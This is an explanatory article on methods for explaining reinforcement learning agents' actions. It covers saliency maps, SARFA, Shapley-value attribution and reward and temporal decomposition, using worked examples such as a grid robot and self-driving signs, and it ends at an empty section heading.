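# Explaining why a reinforcement learning agent acts as it does

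## What a learned agent does and what can be asked about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers call the program an agent and whatever it acts on, such as a board game or a stretch of road, its environment. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, notes that such agents have outplayed people at Go and chess and beaten professionals at poker. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain why these agents act as they do. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, report that these researchers share neither a definition of the term nor a standard for evaluating the results.

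### A robot, a pit and a charger

A robot on a grid three squares wide and two high illustrates the basic terms. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, a charger stands in the bottom right corner, and the square between them is a pit. The *state* is what the agent observes, here the robot's column and row, and each of those two numbers is a *state feature*. The robot has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the charger earns a *reward* of 10, falling into the pit earns −10, and either one ends the episode (one run from start to finish). All other moves earn nothing.

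The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the detour up, right, right, down has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, since the only reward, 10, comes with the fourth move. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent then follows its policy. A second version, usually written Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. For a robot that always takes the detour, the start square has Q-values of 7.29 for up, −10 for right, and 6.56 for left or down, where the robot hits a wall and gets the reward one move later, which multiplies the return by another 0.9.

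The robot has to learn these numbers. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts from a guess for each Q-value. After every move, it shifts the guess for that move part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Suppose all the guesses start at zero and each shift goes halfway. The first trip along the detour changes only the value of the last move, down, which goes from 0 to 5. The second trip raises the value of the previous move to 2.25. The value of the opening move, up, stays at 0 until the fourth trip, when it rises to 0.46.

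The finished table for this grid has sixteen numbers, one for each action in each of four squares, and a person can read them all. A Go board or a camera image has far too many states for such a table, so most methods approximate it with a neural network, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The network takes state features as input and outputs Q-values or action probabilities. Training adjusts its weights in the direction expected to increase return, and neither requires nor records a reason for any action. Qing and colleagues consider it intractable to trace every parameter of such a network, so even experts cannot tell which features it relies on or how it uses them. In their example, a navigation agent gives a driver odd directions without explanation. It may be avoiding a traffic jam, but the driver cannot tell whether it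 has made a mistake.

### What a sequence of decisions adds

Many early advances in explainable AI concerned classifiers, which take one input and return one label. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that this emphasis led researchers to overlook a broader class of problems. Each input a classifier trains on comes with the right answer and does not affect later inputs. An agent's action, however, changes what it sees next, and, as Bekkemoen stresses, it may not get feedback on every decision, so it has to weigh long-term consequences as well as immediate ones.

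The robot's first move, for example, is up, which earns nothing and takes it from two squares away from the charger to three. A method for explaining classifiers can show how much the column and the row each contributed to that choice. Baier and colleagues object that this leaves out how the action serves the agent's long-term objective and how the agent expects to handle what comes after. The omission is especially clear in the grid because the pit is not a state feature. The pit influenced the robot only through a reward of −10 on some earlier run, so dividing credit between column and row cannot show its effect.

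The agent's objective may also need explaining, as may a change of plan partway through or an event that the agent's model of the world did not cover. Baier and colleagues add that people are more likely to treat a system as an agent when it acts over time, so explanations may have to refer to intent and beliefs. This leaves open whether anything inside a trained network corresponds to those words.

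### Explanation targets

The explanation target is what the question is about. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled the methods from three earlier surveys and sorted them by target into five groups. The table shows how many papers they counted for each target, with example questions about the robot.

| Target | Example question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the robot go up from the start square on this run? | 105 |
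| Trajectory | Which moves on this run decided whether it reached the charger? | 11 |
| Policy | How does the robot choose its moves in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the robot trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | How did training lead it to prefer the top row? | 17 |

Policies and single actions together account for 297 of the 328 papers, about nine in ten. The split between those two depends on how papers are classified. Many papers build a policy in a readable form such as a decision tree, which a reader can use either to survey the whole policy or to look up one action. Milani and colleagues file these papers under "feature importance", their heading for the context behind individual actions. Rachum and colleagues count them under policy. So does Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, who reasons that the readable policy is the main product and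 the explanation of any one action follows from it. Rachum and colleagues also concede that some papers leave their target implicit and that readers may interpret them differently. Still, few of the 328 papers address trajectories, objectives or training, and only extensive reclassification would change that.

The table leaves out two targets of explanation. One is behavior that recurs across episodes, a gap that Rachum and colleagues set out to fill. The other is the agent's performance, as distinct from its choice of actions. Baier and colleagues also include the environment, for instance a mismatch between a robot's model of the world and the world itself.

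### Terms for sorting and judging explanations

In *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Amitai and Amir distinguish *local* explanations, which concern the agent's decision in one state, from *global* ones, which describe its overall strategy. Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training, for a policy that wasn't designed to be readable. A *built-in* explanation (often called "intrinsic") needs no extra step because the policy itself has a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules. A *surrogate* falls between the two. It is a simpler model that learns to imitate a trained network in a form people can read, but its policy may differ from the one that is running.

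*Fidelity* is the degree to which an explanation matches how the agent decides. For surrogates, Bekkemoen describes the usual measure as the share of cases in which the copy gives the same output as the original. Suppose someone sums up the robot's policy as "in the bottom row go up, in the top row go right". This rule agrees with the robot in three squares out of four, a fidelity of 75%, but a robot that followed it would run into the right-hand wall forever, directly above the charger, and its return would be 0 instead of 7.29. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another common test, in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and take a large fall in the agent's performance as a sign of high fidelity. The first measure compares outputs and the second compares performance, and the robot example shows that a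 rule can match most of an agent's outputs and still perform far worse.

*Comprehensibility* is how well the intended reader can understand the explanation. A computer can score fidelity on its own, but measuring comprehensibility requires people. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that studies commonly ask participants to rate comprehensibility, and argues that measuring whether an explanation changes what people do is just as crucial. An explanation can be faithful but incomprehensible. For example, a printout of every weight in the network would leave nothing out, but nobody could use it.

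### Fact and foil

Much of the field uses a distinction between the *fact*, which is the event that happened, and the *foil*, which is the alternative it is compared with. Rachum and colleagues introduce it with the example of a barn that burns down. Someone who asks why it burned is implicitly comparing it with nearby buildings that did not. The oxygen in the barn doesn't answer the question, because those buildings contained oxygen too. Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer cites a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from the history of the foil, such as a lit cigarette thrown into the barn's hay.

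The right answer depends on the foil. The pit explains why the robot went up rather than right, but not why it went up rather than left. Going left would have bumped it against the wall and delayed the reward by one step, lowering the return from 7.29 to 6.56.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, made the fullest case that AI researchers should take this seriously. He surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most builders of explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His four main findings are that explanations are contrastive, that people select one or two causes out of very many, that citing a probability satisfies them less than citing a cause, and that explaining is a social act, fitted to what the listener already believes. The finding about probabilities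 is awkward for reinforcement learning, where the natural way to explain an action is by its expected return, which is an average weighted by probabilities.

Following Lipton, Miller argues that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer can ignore every cause the two cases share. But people often ask "why up?" without stating the foil, the alternative they have in mind. A system then has to ask for the foil or guess it, because answering "why up rather than not up?" amounts to listing all the causes.

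Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that all why-questions have a foil. They hold that some are about a plain fact and require an unbroken causal chain as an answer. In their view, people ask these questions out of curiosity and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. Miller also limits his focus to everyday explanations of particular facts, and much of his evidence comes from people explaining things to each other. His work therefore fits a user puzzled by one odd move better than an engineer who wants to know how a whole training run produced the policy.

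### From expert systems to the present field

People wanted such explanations before deep learning. Bekkemoen dates the interest to the early 1970s and to expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program that reasoned from rules. Baier and colleagues note that the ability to justify advice was long considered essential for deploying these systems. MYCIN could display a trace of its own execution. Reinforcement learning is built on Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, judged MYCIN's approach infeasible for these models because the computation is too complex to explain directly. Their method instead fills in sentence templates that say how often an action is likely to lead to a given situation, then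 picks the smallest set of these sentences that proves the recommended action is better than every alternative. In their system for advising students on elective courses, 134 of 182 explanations needed one sentence and the other 48 needed two. Milani and colleagues trace the recent interest in explaining reinforcement learning to a program on explainable AI that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched in May 2017. Bekkemoen started his literature search from 2017 because little existed before then, and by July 2023 he had 189 studies. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024.

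### Where the views part

People who share this vocabulary still give different answers to why the robot went up. Some divide the credit among the inputs, the column and the row. Some cite the consequences the agent expected, a return of 7.29 against −10. Others look for a cause that explains the move in contrast to a foil, and if the foil is going right, they name the pit. Advocates of readable policies would replace the network with a short program, so that people could look up the line that applies. Rachum and colleagues would ask about the robot's habit of going round by the top row rather than the single move. Others look inside the network for the mechanism that produces the move. Some systems generate an explanation in words, and when the agent is a language model, it may generate the explanation itself.

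These views differ on three points. One is whether explaining single actions, however many, also explains the agent's competence, meaning how well it achieves return across the situations it encounters.

Another question is whether an explanation is true of the agent. Khan and colleagues could prove that a recommended action was the best one, and the proof also explained why their system chose it, because the system chose actions by that very criterion. Miller calls an account of why a decision is good a justification, and distinguishes it from an account of how the system reached the decision. A justification of a trained network's decision can be correct even when how the network reached it remains unknown.

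Whether an explanation helps people is a separate question from whether it is true, because the person who gives it and the person who receives it may want different things from it. Miller grants that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may work better than the actual cause.

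## Explaining an action by the inputs that drove it

If a policy gives "up" a high probability in one state and a low one in another, the difference must come from something the agent observed, either just now or, if the network has a memory, earlier in the episode. On this view, an explanation of an action should state how much each observation affected it. A researcher can measure this without understanding the network's weights, by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. The approach works on a policy of any size, and it examines the agent itself rather than a readable copy of it.

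Identifying the inputs that drove an action can also distinguish agents that look the same when they play. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents to copy a strong agent's moves in three Atari video games. For some agents, a few pixels at the top of the screen encoded the strong agent's most probable move. For the others, those pixels held random values. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell by watching which ones relied on the hints. Maps of the pixels that most affected each agent's output showed a clear difference in all three games.

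### Blurring the screen

These pictures are called *saliency maps*. The agent's network receives an 80-by-80-pixel grayscale frame and computes a score for each action, called a *logit*. A final step converts the logits to probabilities. To measure how much one spot on the screen matters, Greydanus and colleagues blur the frame around that spot and leave the rest sharp. They run the network on both versions and compare the results. If zₐ is the logit of action a for the original frame and z′ₐ its logit for the blurred one, the saliency of the spot is

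S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

They do this for every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 blurred frames instead of 6,400. They then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen and overlay it on the frame in color. Applying the same procedure to the network's value estimate gives a separate map for the agent's prediction of its return.

The blur is meant to remove information without adding any. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain, whereas covering it with a gray square would add edges and a color that the network might respond to. Another method, which takes less computation, uses calculus to find the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. Greydanus and colleagues found its maps hard to interpret, and suspect this is because such changes need not correspond to anything that could appear in the game.

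The maps helped the researchers find a fault in their Ms. Pac-Man agents. Several partly trained agents responded to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts chasing them, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that an agent caught by a ghost received zero rather than a penalty.

Their Pong result is harder to interpret. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent was setting up this shot, blurring its own paddle changed its output much more than blurring the ball, which had almost no effect. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits the game's predictability. But they blurred only the current frame, and the network has a memory, so it may already have computed the ball's path from earlier frames. In that case, the ball mattered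 a great deal even though blurring it had little effect.

### Changes specific to one action

The saliency formula sums the squared changes in the logits of all actions, so it can't show which action a spot on the screen made more likely. It can even give a high score to a spot that had no effect on the action probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so if blurring a spot raises each of three logits by 2, the policy is unchanged, yet the spot's saliency is ½ × (4 + 4 + 4) = 6.

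*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method designed to count only changes that bear on the chosen action. In the paper's main example, the chess engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, so the queen matters to White's prospects but doesn't explain this move. Removing Black's pawn on c6 raises the value of a different bishop move and leaves the value of the chosen one unchanged, so the pawn doesn't explain it either. Earlier methods had highlighted both the queen and the pawn.

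SARFA removes one piece at a time and compares the agent's Q-values before and after. It first converts them into shares that add up to 1, where the share of the chosen action â is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

*Specificity*, written Δp, is the drop in this share when the piece is removed. It is zero if all the Q-values fall equally. For *relevance*, SARFA computes shares among the other actions alone and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to measure how much removing the piece changes them. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if those shares stay the same and falls towards 0 as they change more. The piece's score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is meant to be low if either is low.

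Suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and its two alternatives each have a Q-value of 0. The chosen move's share is then 0.79.

| Effect of removing the piece | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen move falls to 0 (like the knight) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| All three moves fall by 5 (like the queen) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One alternative rises to 2 (like the pawn) | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The queen's score is low, as intended. The pawn's should be low too, but it is more than two-thirds of the knight's. When a better alternative appears, the chosen move's share falls even if that move is as good as before, and K only partly corrects for this.

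Puri and colleagues also had three strong players mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA matched their choices better than earlier methods. This is evidence that the maps pick out what matters in the position, but weaker evidence about how the engine chose its move, since an engine could find the experts' move in a different way.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge several limits of SARFA. Since it only removes pieces, it can't show that an empty square mattered, though a chess move often depends on open lines. Removing features can also create impossible states, such as a game of Pong without a paddle. Because SARFA tests each feature separately, it doesn't measure how features work together.

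### Shapley values

Testing features one at a time fails when either of two features would have been enough to cause the action. Suppose a car turns right at a sign that shows an arrow and a distance, and would have turned on seeing either one. Hiding just one of them changes nothing, so both score zero, even though the car turned because of what was on the sign.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, avoids this by considering every combination. Let v(C) be what a group of players C achieves without the others. Player i's marginal contribution to the group is v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), the amount the result changes when i joins. With n players in total, the Shapley value of player i is

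φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every group C that doesn't include i, and |C| is the size of the group. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a 100-member parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do. Whichever party joins second therefore turns a losing vote into a winning one. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so all three, including the party with two seats, have a Shapley value of 1/3.

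Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the difference between what all the players achieve together and what happens with no players.
- **Linearity:** if two games are combined in some proportion, each player's credits combine in the same proportion.
- **Symmetry:** two players who contribute equally to every group get equal credit.
- **Nullity:** a player who never changes the result gets nothing.

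Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but still gives a share to a player who contributes nothing.

SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) applies the Shapley formula to agents. To explain an action, it treats the state features as the players and defines v(C) as the probability that the agent takes the action when it observes only the features in C. By efficiency, the credits add up to the action's probability in the full state minus its probability when the agent observes none of the features. SVERL can also divide credit for the agent's return or for a prediction of that return, and the two can give different answers.

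### Two agents at a junction

Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. They consider two agents that could be driving. Agent A follows the direction if it is visible and otherwise picks a turn at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the right arrow or the 10 miles, and otherwise picks at random. The table gives each agent's probability of turning right.

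| What the agent can see | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two features can be revealed in two orders. For Agent A, revealing the direction first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, and the distance then adds nothing. Revealing the distance first leaves the probability at 0.5, and the direction then adds 0.5. The direction adds 0.5 in both orders and the distance adds 0, so their credits are 0.5 and 0.

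For Agent B, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a credit of 0.25. Hiding one feature at a time would have given both zero.

The credits add up to 0.5 for both agents, not 1, because a car that saw no sign would still turn right half the time. The credits for turning left are the same numbers with a minus sign, since whatever makes a right turn more likely makes a left turn less likely by the same amount.

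### What the agent would do without a feature

Both agents turn right whenever they see the whole sign. Their credits differ only because they would act differently with part of it hidden, and Beechey and colleagues stipulated that behavior for this example. A real policy gives action probabilities only for complete states, so anyone who computes Shapley values has to decide how the agent would act if a feature were unknown.

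One way to hide a feature from an agent is to train a new agent without it. Beechey and colleagues object that the new agent solves a different problem and may not act as the original would have. Another way is to feed the network a special value that means "unknown", but the network won't have learned that meaning if the value never appeared in training. Removing a chess piece doesn't hide what is on its square, because the agent responds to the square as empty.

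Beechey and colleagues prefer the *conditional* approach. They take all the states the agent visits that match the known features, weight each by how often the agent is there, and average the policy's action probabilities:

v(C) = E[π(S, a) | S_C = s_C]

Here π(S, a) is the probability of action a in state S, and the condition limits the average to states whose known features have the given values. They prove that this average is closer to the original policy, in mean squared error, than any other policy that uses only the known features.

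For example, the robot from the previous section makes four moves on its detour, each from a different square. It goes up from the start, right twice along the top row, and down onto the charger. With nothing known, the probability of going up is therefore 0.25. If only the column is known, the probability is 0.5, because the robot could be in either square of the left column. If only the row is known, the probability is 1, because the start is the only square in the bottom row that the robot moves from. Revealing the column first adds 0.25, and the row then adds 0.5. Revealing the row first adds 0.75, and the column then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the row's credit for the move up is 0.625 and the column's is 0.125.

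The *marginal* approach treats the features as independent. It keeps the known features and fills in the unknown ones from a randomly chosen state that the agent visits, even if the combination makes no sense. Suppose the robot's row is known to be the bottom one. The column then comes from one of the four squares on the detour, and half the time this puts the robot in the pit or on the charger, where the episode is over and the policy defines no action. On a chessboard, the same approach could produce a position with two white kings. A network will still output probabilities for such a position, but its training did nothing to make them meaningful.

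The conditional approach has the opposite fault, because it can credit a feature that the policy ignores. At the car's second junction, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. Suppose the policy reads only the arrow. On this route the right arrow always appears with 10 miles and the left arrow with 2, so the distance alone is enough to predict the turn. The conditional approach therefore gives direction and distance 0.25 each, the same credits as for Agent B. The marginal approach pairs 10 miles with a left arrow half the time. The policy still turns left in those cases, so this approach gives 0.5 to direction and 0 to distance, the same credits as for Agent A.

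Earlier researchers often assumed that features were independent without discussing it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that several teams had applied SHAP, a popular software package, to agents' policies. SHAP offered only versions that make this assumption.

In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues defend the conditional approach by arguing that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so it rarely matters whether ignored features get zero credit. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since the conditional approach could still give half the credit to a distance that the network barely uses. Conditional credits show which observations carry information about what the agent will do, whereas marginal credits come closer to showing which inputs the policy responds to, which is what someone checking whether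 the car uses distances would want to know. But marginal credits rely on the policy's responses to states that may never occur.

Beechey and colleagues also warn that the credits are statistical and don't reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. The credits are easy to misread. In the 2025 paper, the team members correct their earlier interpretation of a simulated taxi's coordinates, in which they had considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

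### Computing the credits

With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations to evaluate, and each one requires an average over the states. Beechey and colleagues evaluated every combination exactly for a Minesweeper board with 16 squares, which has 65,536 combinations and about 175,000 states. They describe this as near the feasible limit. An Atari frame of 6,400 pixels would have 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 1,927 digits. In one Minesweeper position, the largest credit for the agent's move went to an opened square whose number was the only clue that settled where the second mine was.

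*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) presents a faster method, FastSVERL, which trains two additional networks. One, the *characteristic model*, learns how the agent would act with features missing. It receives states with random features masked out and is trained to predict the policy's action probabilities in the full state. Many states look the same once masked, so it can't predict the correct probabilities for each one. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average of those probabilities, which is the conditional value v(C).

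The other network, the *Shapley model*, takes a state and an action and outputs a credit for every feature. Training repeatedly picks a random group of features, C, and adjusts the network so that their credits add up to v(C) minus the value with nothing known. It picks groups of different sizes with probabilities that make the Shapley values the best solution. Any remaining gap between the total credit and the required total is then divided equally among the features. The trained network can produce the credits for a new state in a single pass. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the results would be exact if the networks were flexible enough and training found the best possible solution.

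They tested accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, which is small enough to compute the true values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the characteristic model and the networks that estimate credit for return. A mean squared error of 0.01 would mean that a typical estimate is off by about 0.1, which is large compared with a credit of 0.25, although the actual errors may be much smaller. Errors also accumulate, because a Shapley model trained on an imperfect characteristic model reproduces its errors.

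FastSVERL also ran on much larger versions of the game. Going from 24 features to 36 raised the number of states from at least 43 million to at least 280 billion, but training took about the same number of updates, roughly 1.1 to 1.3 million for the characteristic model and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the Shapley model. Nobody can compute the true values for games of this size. As Beechey and Şimşek note, a low training error there shows that the Shapley model matches the characteristic model, which may itself be wrong. They show one position from the largest game, in which the credit goes to the three guesses that together reveal the letters of the code, while a redundant guess and the unused rows get almost none. A good player would attend to the same three guesses, but one plausible result can't establish that the credits are accurate.

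A variant omits the characteristic model. To get a training value for a partly hidden state, it picks one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's probability in that state. In the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. However, it requires matching states, and Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that an agent's stored experience covers continuous states, such as speeds or joint angles, only sparsely.

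The method also works less well when the data come from an earlier policy. Reweighting old experience to resemble the current policy's reduced the error, but fresh data still gave better results. To explain an agent that was still learning, the explanation networks were trained alongside it. When these networks were updated only once or twice per policy update, the error rose sharply whenever the agent improved quickly. Keeping the error fairly low took ten or more updates.

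## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

Dividing credit between the robot's row and column leaves out the charger and the pit, the reasons training produced the move up. If the square between the robot and the charger had been safe, the same training would have taught the robot to go right, given the same row and column as inputs. Training pushes an agent towards actions that bring more return, so on this view the reason for an action is what the agent expects to follow from it.

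Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, point out that people often explain their actions to each other this way. They cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions.

"Expects" is shorthand here, since the agent's expectations are usually a set of Q-values. Most of the methods below break these values into parts that a person can read.

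### Splitting the reward into parts

A single Q-value hides the trade-offs behind it. If a car in a racing game swerves, its Q-values don't show whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore split the reward into named parts, R = Σ R_c, and have the agent learn a separate value Q_c for each part c. These values add up to the ordinary Q-value. To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract part by part:

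Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

For the robot on the grid, the parts could be the charger and the pit. Going up has a value of 7.29 for the charger and 0 for the pit, while going right has a value of 0 for the charger and −10 for the pit. The pit accounts for 10 points of the 17.29-point difference between the two moves.

With more parts, a reader needs help to see which ones matter. In the following invented example, a delivery robot has to cross a busy road and can take a footbridge or drive straight across the road. The numbers are its Q-values for each part.

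| Part of the reward | Footbridge | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Fines for blocking traffic | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Delivery fee | 20 | 19 | +1 |
| Lateness | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Battery use | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | +2 |

The robot takes the footbridge. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list of differences to a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which they compute in two steps:

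1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 7 + 2 = 9. Then find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them, starting with the largest. Collisions alone give 6, which is too little, but collisions and fines together give 10.
2. Remove the smallest advantage from that set, which leaves 6. Then find the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs what is left. Lateness, at 7, is enough.

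The explanation is that fewer collisions and fewer fines together outweigh the delay. It leaves out the delivery fee and the battery. It includes the delay to show why the robot needed both advantages, since the delay would have outweighed either one alone.

Khan and colleagues also looked for a smallest sufficient set of reasons in their explanations for student advising, but they assumed the worst possible value for every reason they left out. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values the agent has learned for those reasons, which makes the explanations shorter and closer to what the agent's preference is based on.

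### Parts that describe the same future

Researchers had split rewards before, but to speed up learning. One such method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), runs Q-learning on each part of the reward separately, so every update assumes the agent will next take the best action for that part alone. The best action can differ between parts, so the learned values can describe futures that a single agent could not have together.

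Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this result in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. An HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept steering into a wall until the episode ended. Its value for treasure was calculated as if it would take the treasure next, and its value for gold as if it would go for the gold instead. Taking the treasure would end the episode, so bumping into the wall had the highest total because that total still counted both future rewards.

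The paper's own method, drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning), first finds the next action with the highest total and then updates every part on the assumption that the agent takes it. If the values are stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, each part provably converges to its correct value under the best policy. In the grid world, a version using networks came very close to the exact values, while HRA's values stayed far off.

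The method also uncovered a problem in a simulated moon landing. Designers often add *shaping rewards*, small extra rewards that guide an agent while it learns. The lander had learned to land safely, but its choices depended almost entirely on these rewards. Even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the minimal explanation consisted mainly of shaping rewards for speed and for distance to the landing pad. This is a problem because an agent that follows shaping rewards may stop doing the task they were meant to teach.

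### When the reward arrives

Splitting the reward into parts doesn't explain why the grid robot goes up rather than left, because those two moves differ only in how soon they bring it to the charger.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents temporal reward decomposition, which splits the Q-value by time instead. For each action, the network predicts the discounted reward at each of the next N steps and the total discounted reward for all later steps. These predictions add up to the Q-value because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations.

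In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which look much alike. The lists do not:

| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner.

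The network learns the list by comparing predictions made one step apart. The reward it predicts for five steps ahead should equal γ times the reward it predicts for four steps ahead after the agent's next move. The target for the first entry is the reward the agent actually receives.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to produce such lists. Averaged over test games, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout, against 387 for the originals, and 1,444 in Space Invaders, against 1,324. Training ran about 10% slower. However, the lists describe the retrained agent, which started by imitating the original and then kept learning, so they are weaker evidence about why the original made a particular move.

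For one position in Space Invaders, the list of predicted rewards had sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, and the next two rewards were spread over several later steps. Each reward in this game counts as one point in training, so the height of a peak is the network's estimate of the probability of scoring at that step. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the list for firing had a reward slightly sooner than the list for waiting, and then the two converged. The choice therefore made almost no lasting difference, which a saliency map of the same frame could not have shown.

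Rewards may mean little to someone who didn't design them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) instead predict the probability of named events at every future step. They tested this on a simulated taxi that uses a unit of fuel with every move and gets stuck in traffic on one move in ten. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up its passenger after four or five steps and drop them off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. The forecasts show that the policy has learned a threshold between 9 and 10 units, which explains an otherwise puzzling detour to the gas station.

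### Comparing two courses of action

A user's foil is often a whole plan. Someone watching an agent cross a grid might ask why it goes up and then right, rather than right as far as the wall and then up. The method of van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, turns this question into a second policy. It gives extra value to the actions the user named and adds this to the agent's own Q-values:

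Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t is the value function the agent learned, Q_I is the bonus for following the user's plan, and the foil policy picks actions by the sum of the two, Q_f. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent follows the user's plan for a while and then returns to the policy it learned.

The method then simulates both policies with a *transition model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms the user knows, such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest". The explanation lists either the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the user's, or all the differences between the two policies' consequences.

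In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of single actions. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the grid was so simple that the next move may have needed no explanation. Contrastive explanations may not always help either. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations and never did worse with them, at least when these were of reasonable size.

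Ruggeri and colleagues object that van der Waa's method follows only the most likely path. In their taxi world, the most likely path has no traffic, but the chance of ten moves without any is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An explanation built on that path would leave out what happens the other 65% of the time. Van der Waa and colleagues allow for a learned model of the environment, so Ruggeri and colleagues overstate their second objection, that the method needs a fully known one. Small errors in a learned model do build up over a long simulation, though. Even with a perfect model, a list of differences doesn't show how the action led to each of them. Structural causal models are meant to show this.

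### Who chooses the parts

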